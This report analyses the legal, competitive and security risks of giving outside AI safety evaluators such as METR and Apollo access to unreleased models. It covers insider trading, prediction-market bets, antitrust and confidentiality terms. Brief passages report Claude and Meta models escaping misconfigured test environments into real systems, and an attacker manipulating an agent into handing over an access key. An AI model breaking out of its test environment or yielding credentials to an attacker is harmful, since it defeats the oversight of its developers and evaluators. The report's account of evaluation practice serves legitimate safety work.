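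In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release adopting new disclosure rules, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists "new products or discoveries" among the things a company should check carefully, but adds that not every product development is material. The SEC treats information as nonpublic until it is available to investors generally, so a model's existence is still nonpublic even if three rival developers have heard about it through gossip. Such leaks weaken a developer's argument that the information is sensitive to competitors, but they don't free anyone to trade on it.

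### Who may not trade

Under Rule 10b5-1, people who trade knowing more than others commit insider trading only if they also breach a duty of trust or confidence (*Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, eCFR). The SEC counts a trade as "on the basis of" information if the trader was aware of the information when trading, with some exceptions for trades that it clearly did not influence.

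*DOJ’S Post* (2026), by the law firm Cohen & Gresser, describes three routes to liability. An employee may trade in the employer's shares, an outsider may misuse a company's confidential information, or someone may improperly pass information to another person who trades. An outside safety researcher could be liable by the second or third route.

The researcher's duty usually comes from a promise. Rule 10b5-2, in the eCFR's *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases*, recognises a duty whenever a person agrees to keep information in confidence. It also recognises one between people with a history of sharing confidences, and normally between spouses, parents, children and siblings. A researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement and then trades on what the model can do therefore risks liability for insider trading as well as a claim for breach of contract.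 A stranger who found the Mythos drafts on Anthropic's website in March 2026 had made no such promise, and would have been much harder to pursue for trading on them.

### What a listed company may tell selected people

The SEC adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") because companies were telling favoured analysts and large investors about their earnings before the public. If a listed company deliberately gives material nonpublic information about itself to certain people, it must publish the information at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must publish within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the mistake, or by the start of the next day's trading in New York if that is later.

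In its first draft, the SEC applied this duty to disclosures made to anyone outside the company. Critics objected that it would disrupt ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and partners, and the SEC narrowed it. The final text, the SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000), covers four groups:

- brokers and dealers
- investment advisers and large investment managers
- investment funds
- shareholders who the company can reasonably foresee will trade on the information

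Most academic and nonprofit researchers belong to none of these groups. A researcher who owns the developer's shares might belong to the last one, but the regulation also exempts disclosures to anyone who "expressly agrees to maintain the disclosed information in confidence". The SEC explained that companies "may properly share material nonpublic information with outsiders" who have a duty of confidentiality and a legitimate business reason to receive it.

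The SEC staff's *Regulation FD* (2010), a set of answers to common questions, says that the recipient must agree to keep the information confidential but does not also have to promise not to trade. A promise only to obey securities law is not enough. Developers already ask outside testers to agree to confidentiality, so Regulation FD gives developers very little reason to refuse them access.

### A listed developer shows a model to a researcher

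Suppose a listed developer gives a university researcher access to an unreleased model on 1 March and plans to announce it on 1 May. The researcher signs a confidentiality agreement, then discovers that the model can do most of what a listed accounting-software company sells.

The developer does not have to announce anything on 1 March. The researcher can test the model, report the finding to the developer and discuss it with colleagues covered by the agreement. If the finding is material to the developer, the researcher may not trade the developer's shares while it remains secret, or tip off a friend who will trade them. Securities law does not require the researcher to sell shares bought before March, and selling them because of a bad test result would break that law. If the developer announces the model on 1 May but leaves out the accounting result, that result is still nonpublic.

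Trading in the accounting-software company's shares is a harder case. Using one company's confidential information to trade in another's shares is called shadow trading. In the main case, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, traded in the shares of another drug company, Incyte, while holding confidential information about Medivation. A jury found him liable in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* explains that the trial court saw the two companies as connected within a niche of the industry, so news about one was material to the other. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory.

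The appeal judges were sceptical of both sides at the hearing on 11 June 2026, and they had not ruled when the law firm Akin Gump described it six days later. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that much of the argument concerned the wording of Medivation's trading policy, which barred trading in "another publicly traded company" and gave examples such as partners and competitors. One judge thought Incyte clearly fell outside the policy, while the trial court had read the examples as illustrations rather than limits. A developer can avoid much of this dispute by specifying in the confidentiality agreement which other companies' shares the researcher may not trade.

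Regulation FD generally does not apply to an unlisted developer, so such a developer has even less reason to cite the rule. The researcher's duty of confidence is the same, because it comes from the promise, not the developer's listing. Whether the developer is listed does affect which shares the researcher could trade by misusing the information.

| | Listed developer | Unlisted developer with a listed partner |
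|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish what it shows the researcher? | No, if the researcher agrees to confidentiality | No, because Regulation FD generally does not cover it |
| May the researcher trade the developer's shares? | Not while aware of facts that are material to it and nonpublic | It has no listed shares, but the ban on fraud also covers private sales |
| May the researcher trade a partner's shares? | Not if the facts are material to the partner, though the law on shadow trading is unsettled | The same |

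A case in the last row would be hard to make mainly because the information must be material to the partner, and most news about a model barely affects a large partner's value. A secret decision to move all the developer's computing work from one cloud company to another might well be material, but a researcher who only sends prompts to the model wouldn't learn of it. If the listed partner shows someone the model, Regulation FD applies to any material facts it reveals about its own business.

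### Around a share offering

A company about to sell shares to the public has to be more careful about publicity. The Securities Act of 1933 bars it from offering the shares before it files a registration statement with the SEC, and publicity that raises interest in the shares can count as an offer. After filing, the law still restricts written offers. Lawyers call the time when these restrictions apply the quiet period, and a developer might reasonably worry about an evaluator publishing very favorable test results during it.

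That is a reason to agree on when the evaluator may publish, but not to refuse access, because showing a model to a researcher in confidence is not an offer of shares. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic until three weeks before the company's shares began trading.

For most registered offerings, Regulation FD also exempts the prospectus and what a company tells investors at a road show, a series of meetings to promote the shares, because other securities rules already govern them. A developer that describes an unreleased model at a road show can hardly claim that securities law stops it from showing the model to a researcher under a confidentiality agreement.

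People who buy the developer's shares can also sue if its registration statement is misleading because it leaves out a material fact. A company that says a model's abilities are important enough to move its share price should therefore check whether its prospectus is misleading if it doesn't mention them. It does not have to reveal every unreleased model, since a company can often lawfully stay silent, but Basic was sued for making false statements about something it could have declined to discuss.

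### Bets on release dates

Some facts that barely affect share prices can be very profitable on a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. A contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If contracts on a model's release this week cost $0.20, traders think the chance is about 20%. Someone who knows the model will come out on Thursday could buy 50,000 contracts for $10,000 and collect $50,000, a profit of $40,000. The same $10,000 invested in a partner whose shares rise 0.5% would earn $50. Few prediction markets are large enough to sell 50,000 contracts at one price, but even a much smaller purchase would earn more than $50.

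In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays the story and an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions held by 60 wallets (accounts that hold cryptocurrency) as probable bets by people with inside knowledge of OpenAI. They included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen wallets with no earlier activity, all opened in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

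The timing of the browser bets is suspicious, but it does not show who placed them. Several wallets may belong to one person, and the owners could be employees, relatives, business partners, outside testers or people who had noticed a public hint. Anyone who searches thousands of wallets will also find some that won by luck, though luck is a poor explanation for 13 new wallets that all bet on the same launch.

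The best-documented case is from Google. On 27 May 2026, prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint charging a software engineer at the company with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, charges that have yet to be tested in court. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the engineer used Google's internal information to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The engineer had allegedly certified that they understood Google's confidentiality policies, and the software that supplied the data carried a "Google Confidential" banner. According to Cohen & Gresser, the bets concerned which person would top Google's list of searches for 2025, not an AI model.

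Prosecutors used those charges because the usual rule against insider trading requires a purchase or sale of a security, and most prediction-market contracts are probably not securities. Morrison Foerster's *Prediction Markets and the Law of Insider Trading* explains that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has a similar rule. In February 2026 the CFTC announced that this rule lets it act against people who bet on confidential information in breach of a duty. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports that the CFTC then filed a civil suit against the Google engineer.

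Wire fraud is a less certain charge. In 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of an executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had bought items before the site featured them on its homepage. Prosecutors had not shown that the choice of featured items was commercially valuable, so they had not established that it was the company's property. In the Google case, prosecutors allege that the search data was valuable and closely guarded. If a developer records why a fact is commercially valuable and protects it accordingly, it may therefore be easier to prosecute someone for betting on it.

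Both people whom an employer or prosecutor has accused in these two cases were employees, and neither case involves an outside safety researcher. This is weaker evidence of researchers' honesty than it seems, because there are so few of them. Suppose each company has 5,000 employees and 50 outside researchers who know its secrets, and everyone is equally likely to misuse them. The chance that both known offenders would be employees is then

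(5,000/5,050)² ≈ 0.98.

An employer can also investigate its own staff more easily than it can investigate outsiders, so the cases can't show that researchers are more trustworthy than employees. Developers already run this risk with their own staff, as the cases show, and on these invented numbers the 50 researchers would raise it by only 1%. A researcher who doesn't know the launch date can't use inside knowledge to bet on it.

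These bets can also reveal launch dates to rivals. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has said that the site gives people a financial incentive to "divulge information to the market". If $309,486 is bet on one launch date and pushes up its price, a competitor watching the market may learn the date a day or so early. A rival with a finished model could respond in that time.

### Rivals and the evaluators they share

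If two companies know each other's prices and launch dates before their customers do, each can avoid competing. One may decide not to cut its price because it knows the other won't, or delay a better product because it knows the other won't launch a rival soon. Customers then pay more or wait longer, even if the companies never signed an agreement.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an understanding to exchange information. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who told each other, on request, what they had last charged particular customers, because these exchanges had kept prices stable. In a later case about plasterboard makers, the Court accepted that some exchanges are harmless or make a market more efficient. Recent, detailed facts about prices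 and future plans are usually riskier to exchange than old or averaged ones.

Competitors that exchange information through an intermediary can still face antitrust claims. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a claim to proceed against oil companies accused of exchanging data on staff pay, partly through a consultant who compiled it. An AI evaluator that works inside competing developers could play a similar role. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that METR would be one of its embedded assessors, weeks after METR's staff had finished their assessment inside Anthropic.

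If an evaluator learns one developer's launch date and carelessly mentions it to another, the first developer can complain of a breach of contract, but it has not agreed to anything with its rival. The position is much worse if both developers give the evaluator their launch dates expecting it to pass them on, and each then holds back a product, because the evaluator has become a conduit for an agreement between them. The evaluator can avoid this by never passing one developer's prices, dates or research plans to another. It could still teach both developers how to detect a model that hides its reasoning, since that would not help either of them avoid competing.

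A recent lawsuit has made developers' contacts with each other more sensitive. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

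Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from competition law for some safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. By 15 September OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Direct talks like these are a more obvious route for competitive information to pass between companies than a shared evaluator is.

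A waiver looks unlikely for now. The head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But the companies may not need a waiver. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Such guidance may be coming. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the FTC and the Department of Justice are revising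 their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

The subscribers allege an agreement about pace, largely on the basis of public statements, and are not challenging the use of outside evaluators. But companies that agree to slow down need a way to check that the others have done so. An evaluator who measures the pace of research at several developers and privately tells each how fast the rest are moving could provide that check, and plaintiffs could cite the arrangement as evidence of an agreement. Measuring one developer's pace and reporting only to that developer and the public is much safer, though public statements can also attract a claim, as they did here. A developer has no good reason to refuse access on competition grounds to a researcher who works only with that developer and passes nothing to its rivals.

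## How far confidentiality terms protect the developer

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were letting outside evaluators work with unreleased models under written terms. These terms give developers good control over what evaluators publish and where they store files. They offer much less protection when someone who has worked inside one developer later advises another.

### The terms in late 2026

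Anthropic gave METR the broadest access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. They work on Anthropic's equipment, so the files can stay on machines the company controls, where a hacker who broke into METR's own network would not find them.

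OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, signed on 16 November, tie access to particular tasks. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which training rewards the model for successful attempts. METR can test checkpoints from that run and read transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. Apollo Research will check four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers, including that training did not reward such behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

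Mowshowitz points out that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised on 12 September. It protects OpenAI better, because a METR researcher who sees the records of one training run learns little about the company's plans for the next, but may also miss a problem that arose in a different run.

Anthropic cannot simply block an unwelcome report from METR, nor can OpenAI block one from Apollo. Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove nonpublic information. METR can then disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

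Apollo also agreed to publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The clause protects OpenAI from careless remarks and Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a good deal of control over whether Apollo can publish facts that nobody wrote down.

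OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks can fully protect a launch date. A much longer delay could make a report useless, since safety findings matter most while the company is still using the model or preparing to release it. Contracts should therefore set a maximum delay. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, a week after finishing its work there.

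Under the criteria Anthropic published in October, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers have given it free use of their models. The rule on shares matters more now that Anthropic is listed, but it does not cover shares in partners or competitors.

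### How the companies and evaluators reached these terms

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators told Reuters that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic announced its terms with METR a week later.

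Stan reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose that large cuts had been made.

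Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is partly reasonable, because a firm new to AI may not realise that a number in its report would let a rival work out how large a model is. But a right to approve the whole report also lets Anthropic hold back an embarrassing conclusion that contains no secrets. A right to redact specific facts would guard against accidental disclosure just as well.

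Reuters reported that the talks also covered two measures against leaks by embedded staff. One was to have the developer's employees watch evaluators work. An observer might notice someone opening files unrelated to the assessment or photographing a screen, but can't control what that person remembers. An observer may also make the developer's staff less willing to talk about problems, and those conversations are a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators.

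The other measure was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would keep someone from hearing one company's plans while sitting in a rival's research meetings, but they could still move to the rival a month later. METR's agreement with OpenAI came only 18 days after its work at Anthropic ended.

The effect of such a ban depends on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. If it covers individuals, METR can send different people to each company. If it covers organisations, METR can work inside only one developer at a time, and the others must wait or find another evaluator. Either version would be stricter than some past practice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four direct competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it nonpublic information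 about their capabilities and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose about it.

### What people remember

Suppose an evaluator spends three months at one developer and learns that the developer wasted most of a year on a training method that looked promising. The evaluator then works at a second developer, whose researchers ask whether the same method might cause safety problems. The evaluator says nothing about the first developer, but sounds unenthusiastic and suggests looking at something else, which may save the second developer a year.

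A contract is a poor way to prevent this. The evaluator might not notice that they had revealed anything, and the first developer would probably never hear about the conversation. If it did, it would have to show that the advice came from its secrets and not from the evaluator's general experience, which is much harder than tracing a leaked document.

METR tries to limit the problem with rules about how staff talk. Under its confidentiality policy, which METR has published in part, staff should comment on developers only from public information. They may say that one public model scored higher than another on a set of tasks. They should avoid remarks such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task", because a listener could infer what METR has seen in private. These rules probably prevent many careless remarks, but they help less when a developer asks an evaluator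 for advice, since good advice draws on experience.

Separate teams offer more protection. An evaluator can assign different staff to each developer and forbid them to discuss nonpublic details with one another. METR already does something similar for individual models by letting only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's answers. Separate teams require more staff, however. Anthropic gave access to six METR employees, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. An organisation that wanted separate teams of six at four developers would need 24 specialists. It would also lose some of the benefit of working with several companies. A researcher who has seen a monitoring system fail at one developer is well placed to spot the same fault at another, so the teams would need some way to clear safety lessons for sharing.

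A waiting period makes a person who leaves one developer wait before working inside a rival. Suppose assessments last four months and the wait is six. Someone who moves to a different developer each time can do embedded work for only four months in every ten, so keeping six places filled takes

6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 people.

Evaluators could still study public models or return to the same developer. But an evaluator who keeps returning to one company may grow too close to it, and few people have the skills for this work. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A Redwood researcher had earlier worked as a contractor at Anthropic, so people from one small nonprofit have worked inside both companies.

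The wait should depend on what the person saw. Someone who has read the training code may need to stay away for many months, but a long wait for someone who only sent prompts to a model would deprive the field of an expert for almost no benefit.

### METR's safeguards and two security incidents

METR does much more to protect confidential information than sign a promise. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and labels documents and chat channels accordingly. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions in a mock interrogation. In its policy, METR warns them about less obvious slips, including calendar entries shown on the screen outside a meeting room and forecasts on public prediction markets. It also logs slips and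 near misses and reviews each one.

METR's staff must log in with strong authentication, usually from approved devices, and automated systems monitor for intrusion. These controls helped METR obtain a SOC 2 Type I certification, which is an auditor's opinion that an organisation had suitably designed controls on a given date. For the stricter Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

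In August, METR (2026) described two notable security incidents from that year. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had written the server's software with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key to a developer's models. The key gave access only to models that any customer could use, but over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing power and partly because the developer had provided the credits for free.

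The May incident came closer to exposing secrets. METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. The database should have held only material from public models, but someone had mistakenly added some output from sensitive models. METR switched the service off during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher later found the flaw and reported it.

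METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time. In May they had tested the exposed service in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the flaw. As far as METR knows, the database did not contain the most sensitive category of information, which includes release dates, model designs and training processes. An outside security firm checked METR's findings on the March incident. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems.

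The May incident should still concern developers, because METR had careful rules for keeping sensitive output separate and the output ended up in the wrong database anyway. Anthropic's arrangement, in which METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment, would have prevented this particular failure. A small organisation that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target, and it has far less money for security than they do.

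Other evaluators have had lapses that let a model out of its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems because a third party had set up a test environment incorrectly. When Meta's Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems, Meta blamed a similar mistake by the testing company Irregular, as Willison (2026) relays in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Nobody reported that a rival had learned anything about the models in these cases, but a developer choosing an evaluator can fairly ask how carefully it configures its systems.

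### The OpenAI firings and the limits of a clean record

None of these incidents is a confirmed leak of pre-release information by an evaluator. The closest case is a dispute at OpenAI, where The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had fired three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

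One of the three was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and says OpenAI cited the researcher's communication with METR as the reason. "Talking to METR was my job," the researcher wrote. Another says OpenAI complained about access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and did not remove when asked. The third took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to a letter all three signed. The three also deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information.

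OpenAI did not explain in detail what the three fired safety researchers had done. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and said the firings were not about raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the firings to the communication with METR.

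Even if true, the allegation is that employees passed information to an outside safety group, and it does not involve that group passing anything to a rival. It does show that a developer needs to tell its staff exactly what they may share with evaluators. Otherwise employees may say too little for fear of losing their jobs. The three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Six weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside auditors.

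The absence of a confirmed leak would be only modest evidence that evaluators are safe. A remark to a friend at a rival company leaves no record, and a developer that does discover a leak may prefer to keep quiet. The number of assessments is also small. METR lists at least twelve reports since March 2023 that it produced in partnership with developers. If each partnership had a 20% chance of causing a leak, the chance that all twelve would pass without one is

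(1 − 0.2)¹² ≈ 0.07.

That would make a 20% leak rate look unlikely. But if only half of all leaks ever come to light, the chance of seeing none rises to

(1 − 0.1)¹² ≈ 0.28,

so a leak rate that most developers would find alarming could easily produce a clean public record. Most of these partnerships also gave METR less access than its staff now have at Anthropic, so they say little about the risks of embedded work.

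Developers' own behaviour is a little more reassuring. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4 and has expanded the practice to more organisations. It knows more than the public about what happened to that information, and it would probably have cut back after a serious leak, although public pressure to accept evaluators may have outweighed such concerns in 2026.

### Bank examiners and auditors

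Bank examiners and auditors have a longer record of handling confidential information than AI safety researchers do. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries. Examiners and auditors see far more valuable secrets than most safety researchers do, and some have misused them.

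In 2024 a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond pleaded guilty to trading on confidential information about banks the examiner supervised, for a profit of about $770,000. In 2014 a court sentenced a former partner at the accounting firm KPMG to 14 months in prison for passing clients' secrets to a friend who traded on them. Thousands of people work as bank examiners and many more as auditors, so a few cases like these suggest that misuse is uncommon, although other cases may have gone undetected.

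Trading records can reveal behaviour that never reaches a court. The accounting scholars Shivaram Rajgopal and Roger White studied the trades of SEC employees, who often know about investigations before the public does. An investor who copied the employees' purchases of American shares and bet against the shares they sold would have beaten the market by about 8.5% a year. The gain came from the sales, which tended to come before a fall in price. The SEC replied that its ethics rules had required many of these sales, such as when employees began work on a case involving a company they held shares in. The study is therefore weak evidence of deliberate misuse, but it shows why a ban on holding shares is simpler to defend than a rule about when to sell them.

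The best parallels for AI evaluators involve people who changed employers. In 2014 a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York joined Goldman Sachs and obtained confidential documents from a colleague who still worked at the Fed. The documents helped Goldman advise a bank that the examiner had supervised, even though the examiner was temporarily restricted from working for that bank. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. The case shows that a waiting period works only if the new employer respects it. KPMG hired people from the body that inspects American audit firms and used their contacts to learn which of its audits the inspectors would check. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. In both cases the new employer had a strong reason to want the information, as a rival AI developer would.

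Knowledge may also pass between clients without any obvious misconduct. Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues studied American takeovers in which the buyer and the target had used the same audit firm, as they had in nearly a quarter of deals between listed companies. These buyers paid smaller premiums over the target's market price, and the effect was stronger when the same local office had audited both. This would fit with auditors' knowledge of the target helping the buyer. But companies that share a local office are often neighbours and may already know each other well, which could also explain the result. Still, the finding suggests that a developer should care more about whether an evaluator's individual staff work for its rivals than about whether the organisation does.

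A bank examiner who discloses secrets can face criminal charges specific to the job, while an AI evaluator's duty of confidentiality comes mostly from a contract. But evaluators have less opportunity to profit by trading on what they learn, because most facts about an unreleased model barely affect a large company's share price. An evaluator such as METR also depends on several developers' willingness to let it in, so one proven leak could end most of its work. An accounting firm can survive a scandal more easily, because the law requires listed companies to hire an auditor and there are few large firms to choose from.

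### Keeping the access itself secret

Evaluators and their critics disagree about whether an outsider should reveal that it has access to an unreleased model. METR shares this information, including the developer's name, only with the researchers involved. Its policy also warns staff against confirming that they do not have access to something. If staff denied having access whenever they had none, a refusal to comment would imply that they had it, so they have to give the same non-answer every time.

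This caution has a commercial reason. If rivals heard that METR had started testing a new OpenAI model, they could infer that the model existed and that its launch was close.

Secrecy about access is a problem for everyone who relies on the evaluator's opinions. If a researcher writes that a company's models seem under control, readers need to know whether the researcher has seen the latest model and whether a contract limits what they can say. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR and took part in the investigation at OpenAI, though the essay gives a personal view. It is about evidence of risk in general, but the argument also applies to access, because readers can't weigh a judgment without knowing what the person making it could see.

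Broad confidentiality clauses can cause this problem by accident, because many define confidential information to include a company's agreements with third parties, which would cover the access agreement itself. Broad clauses can also prevent useful warnings. Anthropic had to loosen its terms for the companies testing Claude Mythos before JPMorganChase could formally tell smaller banks about software flaws the model had found, as American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports.

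Most of the disagreement disappears if the developer treats its relationship with an evaluator separately from the details of each test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both named their embedded evaluators, and Apollo has published the size of its team, the length of its stay and the questions it will study. None of this gives rivals a launch date. METR likewise lists its past assessments and marks which ones involved the developer. A developer has a fair reason to keep secret until release which model is being tested and when, but little reason to hide that an evaluator works with it.

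## Estimating the harm that outside access adds

A developer that gives outside researchers access accepts some extra risk of a leak, however good the confidentiality terms are. A simple model gives a rough idea of the expected harm and of which assumptions affect it most. The leak rates and losses in the model are invented for illustration, except where a source is named.

### A model of the head start

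Suppose a developer keeps a fact secret for *T* days before release, and every day there is the same small chance, *h*, that a rival learns it. The probability that the rival is still ignorant after *t* days is e^(−ht). Adding up this probability over the whole period gives the average number of days the rival spends in ignorance:

∫₀ᵀ e^(−ht) dt = (1 − e^(−hT))/h.

The rival knows the fact for the rest of the time, so its expected head start is

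H = T − (1 − e^(−hT))/h.

If a secret lasts 90 days and has a 60% chance of leaking in that time through existing channels, the daily leak rate is −ln(0.4)/90, or about 1%. A rival is then ignorant of the secret for 59 days on average. Its expected head start is 31 days, counting the 40% of cases in which nothing leaks and the head start is zero.

Outside researchers add their own daily leak rate to the existing one. If they have a 1% chance of leaking the fact during the 90 days, the rival's expected head start grows by 0.25 days, or six hours. If they have a 20% chance, it grows by 5.2 days.

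| Chance that outsiders leak | Days added with no baseline leakage | With 60% baseline | With 90% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 9.3 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

A leak at a random moment in the 90 days comes 45 days before release on average, so the expected gain from the 1% group is 0.45 days (1% of 45) if the rival has no other source. With a 60% baseline, the rival may already know or be about to find out, so a leak gains it only about 25 days on average. With a 90% baseline, a leak gains it about 11 days.

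The argument that rivals would learn the information anyway is therefore sound, but it reduces the estimated harm less than people might expect. Even a 90% baseline chance that they would learn it removes only three-quarters of the harm, while replacing a group that has a 20% chance of leaking with one that has a 1% chance removes 95%. A developer deciding whom to admit should worry more about how careful the outsiders are than about how much the industry leaks.

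### From days to dollars

A head start costs the developer nothing unless the rival can use it. So

added harm = (increase in H) × a × L,

where *a* is the chance that the rival can act on the fact and *L* is the developer's loss for each day of head start.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion, which is about $185 million a day. If each day of a rival's head start cost the company about 1% of a day's revenue, *L* would be roughly $2 million. With *a* at 0.3, the 1% group adds an expected harm of

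0.25 × 0.3 × $2 million = $150,000,

and the 20% group adds about $3.1 million.

The 1% loss is a guess and could be too high or too low. Lost revenue overstates the loss, because a company that serves fewer customers also needs less computing power. But a customer who leaves may stay away for a year. For a training method that saves a rival months of work, *L* could be many times higher.

### Assumptions that favour one side or the other

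Assuming a constant leak rate probably understates the harm from outsiders, because most documented leaks come shortly before release. Suppose the baseline leak has a 60% chance of happening and always comes 12 days before release, as the Mythos story did. Existing channels then give the rival an expected head start of only about seven days, so outsiders who might leak at any time add more to it. The 1% group adds 0.38 days instead of 0.25.

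But outsiders often get access late. METR, for example, had about 28 days with GPT-5. If the 1% group has access for only the last 28 of the 90 days, and the baseline again leaks at a constant rate, the group adds 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half.

Outsiders may also learn facts that would not leak through other channels. An embedded evaluator might learn that a model fails at a task its developer plans to advertise, a fact unlikely to appear in a draft blog post. For such facts, the column with no baseline leakage applies, and the added head start nearly doubles.

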